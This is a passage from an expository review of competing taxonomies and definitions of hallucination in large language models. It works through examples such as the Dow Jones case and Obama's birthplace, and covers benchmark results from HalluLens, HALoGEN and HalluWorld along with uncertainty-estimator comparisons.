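The hardest cases have several possible sources, each with a different answer. Suppose a user confuses the Dow Jones Industrial Average with the S&P 500 index and asks the model to confirm that the Dow tracks 500 companies. The model searches the web and finds a page that wrongly calls the Dow an index of 30 stock indexes, the same mistake as in Ji and colleagues' example. In training, the model correctly learned that the Dow tracks 30 companies.

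| Answer | User's message | Retrieved page | Stored knowledge | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "500 companies" | Agrees | Contradicts | Contradicts | No |
| "30 stock indexes" | Contradicts | Agrees | Contradicts | No |
| "30 companies" | Contradicts | Contradicts | Agrees | Yes |

If the source is the whole prompt, including the retrieved page, the contradiction definition makes all three answers intrinsic errors, because each conflicts with some part of the prompt. The origin definition gives a worse result, because it marks only the true answer, "30 companies", as an error. That answer takes its number from the page and its noun from the user's message, and neither supports the combination, so it counts as intrinsic. The other two answers don't count as hallucinations, because an annotator could find support for "500 companies" in the user's message and for "30 stock indexes" on the page.

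Always trusting the model's stored knowledge wouldn't solve this. If the user had asked for the Dow's latest closing value, a page from that evening would be a much better guide than anything the model learned months earlier. If the user had asked only how the page describes the Dow, the correct answer would be "30 stock indexes". Annotators need a rule for choosing which reference to use, based on the request.

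## Categories proposed for general-purpose models

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several sets of categories for general-purpose models. When there is no source text to check an answer against, these sets use the user's instruction, the model's own earlier statements, the real world or the model's training data instead. Errors in answers to open questions can therefore be classified. But the categories differ from set to set, and sometimes an answer that counts as an error in one set does not count as one in another.

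### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two groups. A *factuality hallucination* conflicts with known facts about the world or can't be checked against them. A *faithfulness hallucination* departs from what the user supplied or requested, or from the rest of the model's own answer.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
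| Factuality | Factual fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The model answers a question it should have translated |
| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The document says the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region, and the summary says in mountain ranges |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | Solving 2x + 3 = 11, the model reaches 2x = 8 and then x = 3 |

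The factuality group works well for open questions. "Paris" and "Lyon" were both extrinsic answers to the question about France's capital, but under this group "Lyon" is a factual contradiction and "Paris" isn't an error.

The line between contradiction and fabrication is less clear. The claim about Edison contradicts the known fact that Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone. No reference book records that there was never a Parisian tiger, so an annotator has to infer this from the lack of evidence for one. This inference is harder to make about an obscure beetle than about a tiger in Paris.

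*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) used similar types to label faulty spans in a small model's Arabic answers. It labelled spans because one answer can combine a wrong name with an invented source. Factual contradictions made up 58.9% of the spans, context inconsistencies 27.4%, factual fabrications 11.1%, nonsensical or irrelevant responses 1.5% and logical inconsistencies 1.1%. A single label for false answers would not have shown a developer that wrong facts were about five times as common as invented ones.

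The faithfulness group is more mixed. When a model answers the question about France's capital instead of translating it into Spanish, its reply is true, and it has no document to misrepresent. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey that adopts the same three faithfulness types, gives an even milder example, in which a user asks for a one-sentence summary and gets a full paragraph. Every statement in that paragraph could be accurate. If such cases count as hallucinations, a model's hallucination rate depends partly on how well it controls answer length, and readers can no longer use it to judge how far to trust what the model writes.

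Instruction inconsistency is still a useful label because it covers output in the wrong language and unrequested comments, for which translation annotators had no category. But better instruction-following would fix these faults, and checking facts wouldn't help, so it would make more sense to count them separately from hallucinations.

The mistake in the equation fits several labels. Huang and colleagues call it a logical inconsistency because x = 3 doesn't follow from the previous line, 2x = 8. But 8 / 2 = 3 is also false, and x = 3 conflicts with the user's equation, since 2 × 3 + 3 is 9, not 11. If the model had written only "x = 3", there would be no earlier line to contradict, and an annotator would have to choose one of the other labels for the same wrong answer. A developer can tell from the label "logical inconsistency" which step went wrong, but learns nothing more from calling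 the step unfaithful.

### Conflict with the input, earlier output or facts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey whose first version dates from 2023, sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with:

- An *input-conflicting* hallucination deviates from the user's instruction or material. In their example, a summary of a text about a friend named Hill calls him Lucas.
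- A *context-conflicting* hallucination contradicts what the model wrote earlier. The model names Adam Silver as the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, and a few sentences later calls him Stern, the name of a former commissioner.
- A *fact-conflicting* hallucination contradicts established knowledge or can't be verified. The model names the wrong woman as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal.

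The two surveys use the word "context" differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. Huang and colleagues use it for material the user provides, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the model's own earlier output. The mistake about the Nile is therefore a context inconsistency in Huang and colleagues' survey and an input conflict in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

Zhang and colleagues also use "conflict" more broadly than usual. They gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to in Japan. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention. They call this a clear input conflict, but the answer adds to the paragraphs without contradicting them, so Ji and colleagues would have called it extrinsic.

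They also treat all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting, to have a clear standard. They acknowledge that others disagree, and that an idea for a research paper may be unverifiable but harmless. The rule makes annotation simpler, but it gives a model's suggestion for a new experiment the same label as a false date.

A model's earlier output is a poor reference for judging its later output when the earlier output is wrong. If a model corrects its own wrong date for a treaty, a strict annotator would have to mark the correction as a context-conflicting hallucination.

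Unlike Huang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues list some faults that shouldn't count as hallucinations: ambiguity, incompleteness, bias, and refusals to give information. An answer is ambiguous, for example, when it describes France's capital only as the capital of a European country. These exclusions keep the category from covering every bad answer, though some cases remain doubtful. In their example of an incomplete answer, the model says there are four steps for changing a tire but gives only two, so the answer also contradicts its own opening sentence.

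### Consistency with the training data

Yejin Bang, who led the 2023 evaluation of ChatGPT, and Ziwei Ji, who led the 2022 survey, redefined intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination with colleagues in *HalluLens*. Under their *training-data definition*, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

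They treat factuality as a separate matter. An answer can be false without being a hallucination, or a hallucination without being false, as these examples from the paper illustrate:

| Request | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| When was the latest Summer Olympics? (The correct answer is 2024, but the model's training data end in September 2023.) | Tokyo, in 2021 | Factuality error, not a hallucination |
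| According to this document, where did the 2024 Olympics take place? (The document says Mars.) | Paris | Intrinsic |
| Tell me about Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong. (No such shop exists.) | It is known for its unique collection of novels | Extrinsic |

The argument for separating hallucinations from missing or outdated knowledge is that they need different remedies. A model that declines to describe Storyhouse avoids a hallucination but gains no knowledge. A model with outdated knowledge of the Olympics needs newer information, which a search could supply.

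*HalluLens* includes three tests for extrinsic hallucination. It generates new questions for each evaluation because a fixed set may end up in later models' training data. In the first test, models answer 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages. In the second, they write at least a paragraph in response to each of 250 prompts, and another model checks every claim against Wikipedia. In the third, they receive questions about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. The table gives percentages for four of the 13 models, all from 2024.

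| Model | Short questions refused | Wrong when answered | Correct, of all questions | Claims supported in long answers | Nonexistent things accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 86.4 |

GPT-4o answered the most short questions correctly but described nonexistent things in 42% of cases. Llama 3.1 405B rarely did that but refused more than half of the questions it should have been able to answer. Per 100 short questions, GPT-4o gave about 43 wrong answers and Llama about 12. A single rate for "extrinsic hallucination" would hide these differences, and training a model to refuse more often could improve one result while worsening another.

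Separating errors that are inconsistent with the input (intrinsic hallucinations) from other errors made comparison clearer. On a news summary test that *HalluLens* recommends for measuring intrinsic hallucination, GPT-4o's rate in December 2024 was 1.5%. That rate does not measure how accurately the model answers obscure questions, and someone who knew only how well GPT-4o summarized would have badly misjudged those answers.

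### Is the standard internal to the model?

Bang, Ji and colleagues argue that factuality needs an outside authority, which may be hard to define or controversial, whereas the reference for hallucination is internal to the model. This idea has several problems, though it is attractive because it would let evaluators decide what counts as an error without disputing what is true.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a substitute, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. An answer to a short question counts as correct if it agrees with an answer taken from Wikipedia, as in an ordinary test of factual knowledge. The third test also depends on outside references, because the researchers checked databases or searched the web to make sure that the invented animals and businesses didn't exist.

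Training data also contain contradictions. *HalluLens* doesn't count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Under this rule, a model trained on both news reports and conspiracy websites could write that Barack Obama was born in Kenya without hallucinating. Training a model on more of the web increases the number of false statements that the rule exempts. The paper's own test of short questions can't apply the rule. If a model learned a wrong date from a website in its training data, its answer wouldn't be a hallucination under the definition, but the test would count it as one.

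The meaning of "consistent" is also unclear. Nothing in the training data is likely to contradict the existence of a bookstore called Storyhouse, so the example works only if a consistent answer must be supported by the data. But a model can multiply two long numbers correctly even if no document contains the result. To accept that answer, the definition has to include whatever follows from the training data as well as what is stated there, and nobody can list everything that follows from trillions of words.

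Web search complicates the definition further, because any page the model retrieves becomes part of its input. Suppose a model trained before the Paris Olympics has a search tool and is asked which city hosted the most recent Summer Games. If it answers "Tokyo" without searching, its answer agrees with its training data and isn't a hallucination. If it finds a page about the Paris Games and still answers "Tokyo", the answer is an intrinsic hallucination. The model therefore gets a better label for not searching, even though the user is equally misinformed in both cases.

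The distinction between outdated and invented answers is still worth keeping, and people can draw it without access to the training data if they know when the data end. That date can explain why a model names the Tokyo Olympics as the most recent Games, but not why it describes a shop that never existed.

### Tracing errors to the training data

*HALoGEN* uses training data for a different purpose. It counts a statement as a hallucination if it conflicts with established knowledge or isn't supported by the user's document, wherever the model got it. Only then do the researchers search training data for a possible origin. They distinguish three types:

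- *Type A*: the training data contain the correct fact.
- *Type B*: the training data contain the false claim, or a statement that becomes false out of context.
- *Type C*: the training data contain neither.

An error can be both A and B. The paper's example is a collection of text with accurate reports that Obama was born in Hawaii and false claims that he was born in Kenya.

The study tested 14 models on nine tasks. GPT-4's rate of false or unsupported statements ranged from 3% in summaries to 86% in a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether 7,411 is a prime number. The researchers then traced some of the errors made by several models:

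| Task | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python programs | Names of packages missing from the official index | 38% to 72% of the names were in the training text searched, depending on the model (Type B) |
| Naming the colleges that US senators attended | The correct college | It was commonly present for the Llama models (Type A) |
| Describing meetings between people who never lived at the same time | Both names in one document | They rarely appeared together, so few errors were Type B |

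These results count against any single explanation of hallucination. When a model was asked about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born, its training data probably contained no account of one. But when it named a nonexistent package, the name had often appeared in that data. Cleaning the training data might therefore reduce the package errors, but it would do little to prevent errors like the one about the meeting.

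The package figures are less reliable than they look. The highest, 72%, comes from 21 of 29 names that Llama 3 70B produced. Llama's training data aren't public, so the researchers searched C4, a large collection of web text, instead. Of the eight models in this part of the study, only OLMo had publicly disclosed training data, and its figure was 38%.

Some of the "hallucinated" packages also weren't mistakes. The researchers note that a package's name in the index can differ from the name programmers use in their code. One name on their list, `rest_framework`, is the correct way to import a package that the index lists as `djangorestframework`. Others, such as `your_project_directory`, look like placeholders for the user to replace. These names would naturally appear in training data, so counting them as hallucinations inflates the share of Type B errors.

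The test for each type also changes from task to task. For a package, finding the name was enough to count the error as Type B. For an invented meeting, both people had to appear in the same document, but the document didn't have to describe a meeting. For a senator, documents had to support the false claim about the college. A developer therefore can't compare the share of Type B errors across these tasks.

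Finding a fact in the training data also doesn't prove that it influenced the answer. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future studies test the effect of adding or removing particular texts. The Type A label establishes only that missing information wasn't the problem. It doesn't explain why the model failed to use the information it had, and it adds almost nothing for a calculation such as 8 / 2, since any large collection of text contains the correct result many times.

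### One answer under seven schemes

Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and its training data contain both the truth and the false claim. The table gives each scheme's label for this error when the user asks where Obama was born, and when the user asks for a summary of a short biography that says he was born in Hawaii and doesn't mention Kenya. The labels come from applying each scheme's definitions.

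| Scheme | Open question | Summary of the biography |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, 2020 | Not covered | Extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues, 2022 | Intrinsic, with world knowledge as the source | Intrinsic |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Open-domain | Closed-domain |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual contradiction | Context inconsistency, and also a factual contradiction |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fact-conflicting | Input-conflicting, and also fact-conflicting |
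| *HalluLens* | Not a hallucination | Intrinsic |
| *HALoGEN* | Types A and B | Extrinsic |

Most of the newer schemes agree that the answer to the open question is false, and only *HalluLens* does not count it as an error. All seven schemes find an error in the summary, but of the four that use the terms intrinsic and extrinsic, two call it intrinsic and two call it extrinsic. *HALoGEN* uses a different scheme for each column because it returns to the original definition for summaries.

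The summary also shows that the two surveys' categories can overlap. The claim is both false and unfaithful to the biography, so it belongs in two categories. An annotator who may choose only one label has to leave one of these problems unrecorded, and two annotators may choose different labels.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic in 2025 and 2026

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are still used alongside the new categories, but they now have more meanings. If a summary adds a correct fact that isn't in its article, such as the election year 2016, *HALoGEN* still classifies the addition as extrinsic, as it was in 2020. *HalluLens* would call it intrinsic, because it defines intrinsic hallucination to include anything the input doesn't support. One of the tests it recommends for intrinsic hallucination labels faulty sentences as either "contradictory" or "unverifiable" and counts both, although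 Ji and colleagues had used this difference to separate intrinsic from extrinsic errors.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* keeps the contradiction definition but applies it to an open question. In its example, a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* correctly names Jane Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The survey labels this detail extrinsic because it isn't in the "ground truth data", while acknowledging that it may be accurate. Austen did finish a first version of the novel that year. Because the survey uses the ground truth data as the source, it counts a correct detail as a hallucination when that data omits it.

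Huang and colleagues describe extrinsic errors differently, as output that no one can verify against either the source or external knowledge bases. By that description, the year 2016 wouldn't be extrinsic, because anyone can look it up.

A developer who reads that a new model has few intrinsic hallucinations could therefore conclude only that it rarely contradicts documents, or also that it rarely adds claims that aren't in them. A model may rarely contradict documents but often add such claims.

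### Whether the types predict which detector works

If a category groups errors that have something in common, the same detector might be expected to work throughout it. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, provide evidence on this. An uncertainty estimator gives each response a score that should be high when the model is unsure. One of the simplest adds up how improbable the model found each word it wrote:

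U = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, yₜ is the word at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that word given the words before it. U is 0 if the model assigned every word a probability of 1. It rises as words become less probable and as the response gets longer.

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 estimators, using definitions close to those in *HalluLens*. They used RAGTruth for intrinsic hallucination and the three *HalluLens* tests for extrinsic hallucination. RAGTruth is a collection of responses based on supplied documents or data, in which people have marked the unsupported spans. The researchers needed models whose responses people had already annotated and whose word probabilities they could calculate, which left only Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2, all small and old. Newer models might behave differently.

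The table gives average results for five of the measures. Each figure is the probability that a bad response gets a higher score than a good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | RAGTruth (intrinsic) | Short questions (extrinsic) | Long answers (extrinsic) | Nonexistent things (extrinsic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
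| Total improbability (U) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Average improbability per word | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Probability of contradictory wording | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The fourth measure is high when many of the other words the model would probably have chosen at each point would have contradicted what it wrote. This measure was among the most consistent. The fifth has the model answer ten times and measures how poorly the answers support one another.

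That last measure worked fairly well for short questions but was worse than guessing for nonexistent things, though both tests are supposed to detect extrinsic hallucination. A likely reason is that a model can accept the same false premise ten times in a row. Response length shows the opposite pattern. It was useful for RAGTruth and for nonexistent things, which belong to different types, and useless for long answers. (Most of the long answers from at least one model ran into the length limit, so there was little variation to measure.)

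Agnimo and colleagues also ranked the estimators on each test and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they kept the model the same and changed the test, the average τ was only 0.09 to 0.13. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.1 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 55% of the pairs of estimators, compared with 50% by chance. When they kept the test the same and changed the model, τ was 0.71 for long answers, 0.66 for short questions, 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for nonexistent things.

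So the task mattered much more than the label "extrinsic". RAGTruth was the only intrinsic test, so the study can't separate the effect of that type from other features of the collection, such as response length. In Llama 2 13B's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Among responses of similar length, the number of words was almost no help, and U stayed useful for Mistral but not for either Llama model.

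RAGTruth also allows a fairer test of the contradiction definition, because its annotators recorded whether each unsupported span conflicted with the source or merely had no basis in it, and the responses, task and models are the same for both types. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the estimators by how well they detected responses with each type of error. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama 2 7B, 0.85 for Llama 2 13B and 0.93 for Mistral. This is partly because 41% to 59% of the responses with a conflict also contained a baseless claim.

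The result changed when the researchers considered how much of each response was faulty. They ranked the estimators by how much the remaining responses would improve if a user discarded the most uncertain ones. For all three models, the rankings for conflicts and baseless claims were negatively correlated, and no estimator was among the five best for both types. But another way of scoring the same data gave positive correlations. The distinction between contradicting a source and adding to it may therefore help someone choose a detector, but only after they decide whether to look for any error at all or for responses that are mostly wrong.

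## Stating what a claim is checked against

The seven schemes gave one false birthplace different labels largely because they checked it against different things, such as a biography, established facts or the model's training data. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (December 2025, revised June 2026), Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that researchers keep a single definition and, each time they use it, state what they are checking claims against.

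### The definition

Anyone who applies the definition has to specify four things:

- The *reference world*, W, is whatever counts as true for the task. Formally, W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, conversation, logs), and R is a set of rules about which states and histories can occur together.
- The *view*, V, is the part of W that the model has access to for a given input x.
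- The *conflict rule*, P, decides which source wins when two disagree.
- The *claims*, C(y), are the separate factual statements that a user can find in the output y.

A truth function T then gives each claim c one of three values: true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if

T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y)

where T depends on W and P.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion. Analysts had expected $2.3 billion, and the chief executive blames supply chains for the shortfall. A model's summary gives the right revenue but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. Here W is the article, the model's input includes all of it, and no outside source can override it. The revenue claim is true but the other two are false, so the summary contains hallucinations.

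The final condition doesn't mention the view, so a model can hallucinate about something it never saw. In another example, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which is false even though the model had no documents to consult. The view is more useful for finding the cause of an error. An agent that gives the wrong location for a file has misread the list of files if it saw the whole list, but probably guessed if it saw only half.

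### One answer under two conflict rules

Suppose a user asks where Sherlock Holmes lived. Let W contain both Arthur Conan Doyle's stories and the historical record, according to which Conan Doyle invented Holmes.

| Answer | The stories win | The historical record wins |
|---|---|---|
| "He lived at 221B Baker Street" | True | False |
| "He never lived anywhere, because he is fictional" | False | True |

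Both columns use the same answers and reference world, and differ only in the conflict rule. Most people who ask this question want the address from the stories, but a pupil who has to separate real detectives from invented ones would want the other answer.

A conflict rule also settles the Dow Jones example, in which the user's message, a retrieved page and the model's stored knowledge all disagreed. The contradiction definition made all three answers errors. With a conflict rule, only "30 stock indexes" counts as true if answers are checked against the page, and only "30 companies" if they are checked against the facts about the world.

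Someone still has to choose the rule. Liu and colleagues concede that this choice may be subjective, but point out that every evaluation already depends on one, usually unstated. They also recommend telling the model which rule applies, because otherwise a test partly measures whether the model guessed the evaluator's preference.

No fixed ranking of sources works for every question. In the paper's retrieval example, documents count as correct and override the model's memory. Under this rule, the true answer would count as a hallucination when checked against the faulty page about the Dow. The opposite rule, which puts memory above documents, would fail for the Dow's latest closing value. The definition doesn't specify which rule to use for a given request.

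### Older definitions as settings

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier definitions differ only in their choices of W, V and P. The table follows their paper's settings for summaries, open questions, retrieval and web pages, and adds a setting for *HalluLens*.

| Kind of error | Reference world W | View V | Conflict rule P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported material in a summary | The article, treated as complete | The whole article | The article wins |
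| False answer to an open question | Facts about the world | No documents, only the model's memory | The facts win over memory |
| Error in an answer based on retrieval | The searchable documents and world knowledge | The retrieved documents | Documents win over memory |
| Extrinsic error in *HalluLens* | The training data | The question | Any passage that supports the answer wins |
| An agent's false belief about a web page | The page as it currently is | The page's code | The page wins over the instruction |

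An example for the last row is a user telling an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click "Submit", its action implies that such a button exists, which is false. Liu and colleagues count such false beliefs as hallucinations, but not poor plans or ignored instructions. Their definition therefore excludes what Huang and colleagues called instruction inconsistency, such as answering a question that the user asked the model to translate.

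### When a missing fact counts as false

The word "complete" in the first row of the table determines how to judge claims that the source doesn't mention. Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) contrasted the closed-world assumption with the open-world assumption. (He is not the Reiter who studied basketball reports.) An airline's database lists all its flights, so if no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a reader who makes the closed-world assumption can conclude that it doesn't. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves the answer unknown. Reiter warned that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the subject.

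The TechCorp example relies on that assumption because, under its rules, the article is complete. Without those rules, a reader couldn't tell whether the chief executive praised the company's performance, since she could have done so while also blaming suppliers. The claim that TechCorp exceeded expectations would still be false.

The London mayoral article gives a fuller comparison:

| Claim in a summary | Article may be incomplete | Article declared complete |
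|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson is the current mayor | True | True |
| Sadiq Khan is the current mayor | False | False |
| Sadiq Khan is a former mayor | Unknown | False |
| The election is in 2016 | Unknown | False |

An evaluator needs the right-hand column to reproduce the 2020 count of hallucinations, because Maynez and colleagues counted all unsupported material, true or not. Reproducing Ji and colleagues' categories takes both columns. A claim is intrinsic if it is false in both, and extrinsic if it is false only when the article counts as complete. With only one column, extrinsic claims either aren't hallucinations, because the article counts as incomplete, or can't be distinguished from intrinsic ones, because it counts as complete.

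The new definition does not distinguish the two types in the origin definition. Maynez and colleagues called "former mayor" intrinsic and "2016" extrinsic, but the truth function gives the two claims the same values in both columns. The new definition can therefore reproduce which outputs researchers counted as hallucinations in 2020, but not how they sorted them.

Declaring an article complete can also produce a contradiction. Suppose it reports that a factory will open in either Leeds or York. The article doesn't establish that the factory will open in Leeds, so that claim counts as false, and so does the same claim about York. Yet one of the two must be true. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a database that contains only plain facts and simple if-then rules, but news articles often contain "either ... or" statements.

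If the source may be incomplete, however, an invented claim may not count as a hallucination. In Liu and colleagues' retrieval example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia. The system retrieves a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. They mark both claims about Freedstadt as false but the population as unknown, so the answer wouldn't have counted as a hallucination if the model had made up only the population.

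Some of their labels also seem to be based on the real world and others on the world of the film. In the real world, Freedonia has no capital and no inhabitants, so all three claims are false. In the world of the film, all three would be unknown, because the retrieved page doesn't establish the capital or the population. Like the question about Sherlock Holmes, this example requires a decision about whether to check claims against fact or fiction.

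A sensible compromise is to declare a reference complete for only some kinds of facts. The official index of Python packages is meant to list every package it distributes, so an evaluator can treat an unlisted one as nonexistent. An encyclopedia isn't meant to list every bookstore in Hong Kong, so the lack of an entry for Storyhouse doesn't prove that the store doesn't exist.

### From claims to a verdict

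One false claim is enough to make an output a hallucination, and fifty false claims have the same effect. *FActScore* had used a different measure two years earlier. Like Liu and colleagues, *FActScore* (2023) makes truth relative to a chosen source that users trust, but it reports a proportion:

score = supported claims / all claims

An answer with fifty claims scores 0.98 if one is unsupported and 0 if all are. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, both answers simply count as hallucinations if the unsupported claims are false.

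The all-or-nothing verdict also penalizes length. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10% for five claims and 40% for 25. Answers in the factual test that *It's All Training* (2026) describes fall roughly within that range of lengths. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figures would differ, but a model could still lower its hallucination rate considerably by writing less. *FActScore* has a similar weakness, since a model that offers only a few safe facts can score well.

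The two measures treat claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts in opposite ways. In *It's All Training*, a language model judges each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but only supported claims add to the score. A claim about Freedonia's population would therefore lower the score as much as a falsehood. This penalizes inventions that the reference doesn't contradict, but it also penalizes true statements that the reference omits.

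*FActScore* is simpler partly because it doesn't handle conflicting information. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists its assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and information in the source doesn't conflict. Liu and colleagues drop the last assumption by adding a rule for conflicts. Their verdict still weights every claim equally, so a wrong middle initial counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

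Both approaches can also miss falsehoods that arise from combining true claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports every claim in it, so it gets a perfect score, but some claims are about an American football figure and others are about a swimmer of the same name. A reader would think they were one person. The definition covers this error only if C(y) includes the implied claim that the paragraph describes one man.

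Extracting claims therefore requires interpretation. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), an earlier formal account of checking statements against identified sources, defines attribution first for sentences that make sense on their own and then for those whose meaning depends on context. Liu and colleagues leave extraction to whoever designs the test and acknowledge that hedged statements, such as "the meeting was probably on Tuesday", may need their own rules.

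### Calibration and retrieval

Some researchers regard hallucination mainly as a problem of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They argue that models hallucinate because training rewards guessing over expressing uncertainty. Liu and colleagues reply that better calibration wouldn't correct a wrong picture of the world. Suppose an agent is making a payment on a page with a "Submit" button, but its internal picture of the page leaves the button out. A well-calibrated agent might express uncertainty about how to finish, but the payment still wouldn't go through.

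That is a good point about completing the task, but an agent that admits its uncertainty makes no false claim, so it doesn't hallucinate under their definition. They accept this when they write that a model with a poor picture of the world can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, while one with an excellent picture can hallucinate through overconfidence.

Their formula doesn't quite match their explanation of it. They describe hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world, and they want to exclude cases in which a model knows that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. But the formula depends only on the output, so it counts a false claim whether the model misremembered, guessed or lied. Their explanation depends on the cause of the error, which, as van Miltenburg and colleagues argued about narrow systems, nobody can reliably infer from the output alone.

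Liu and colleagues agree with other researchers that retrieval helps a great deal, because it enlarges the view. It works best when W consists of separate facts that someone has written down. Those other researchers expect retrieval or better memory to solve the problem, but a model can still misread a retrieved page or follow the wrong one of two conflicting pages. Retrieval also can't supply an answer that the model has to work out, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

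### Testing the definition in worlds built for the purpose

An open question has no complete reference world. Liu and colleagues suggest using a limited, dated one, such as a particular copy of Wikipedia, and accept that an evaluator then measures agreement with that copy, not truth. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) solved the problem by building worlds simple enough to specify in full.

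The benchmark has three parts, each with questions for models to answer. The first has 839 questions about rooms on a grid, with features such as locked doors, fires and rising water. The second has 350 questions about chess games. The third has 529 questions about recordings of GPT-4o-mini working at a computer's command line, taken from 132 runs.

A program calculates the correct answers for the grids and chess games, so no annotator has to judge them. The command-line part is less independent, because GPT-5.4 wrote its questions using the recordings, and the researchers kept those that GPT-5.4 itself had rated as clearly answerable and fairly difficult.

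The questions fall into five types. Perceptual questions are about what the model can currently see, memory questions are about earlier observations, and causal questions are about what an action would lead to. Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognizes the limits of the evidence, and compound questions require combining information from several places. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two models, both with extended reasoning.

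| Question type | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, chess | GPT-5.5, command line | Claude Opus 4.6, grid | Claude Opus 4.6, chess | Claude Opus 4.6, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Causal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 10.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | not tested | 23.1 | 3.4 | not tested | 39.4 |
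| Compound | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| All | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 |

A single rate would hide differences between the types. On the grid, extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate for perceptual questions from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its rate for causal questions from 20.1% to 25.2%.

The difficulty of a question type varies from one world to another. GPT-5.5 got a quarter of the causal questions wrong on the grid and under 1% at the command line, but it did worse on uncertainty questions at the command line than on the grid. Claude Opus 4.6 got 22.7% of the perceptual chess questions wrong, although Liu and colleagues conclude that leading models have nearly solved perception. Those questions include whether White can legally capture a certain pawn, which takes more than reading the board.

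The benchmark also departs from the definition it is meant to apply, because its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers. If a model answers "can't determine" when the evidence is sufficient, the benchmark counts this as a hallucination, even though the model has made no false claim about the world. A model that guesses the contents of a room it has never seen is also marked wrong, even if the guess is true.

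The high rates for uncertainty at the command line need similar care. Liu and colleagues interpret them as a failure to decline when the evidence is insufficient. But in both published examples, the correct answer is that the recording contradicts the claim. One is about whether a saved file contains the results of training on a dataset. It doesn't, because the script only counted the examples in the dataset.

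Comparisons between models with and without extended reasoning are also uneven. At the command line, the reasoning models got 6% to 21% of the questions wrong, and the others got 26% to 57% wrong. But the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens, while the others could write only 256.

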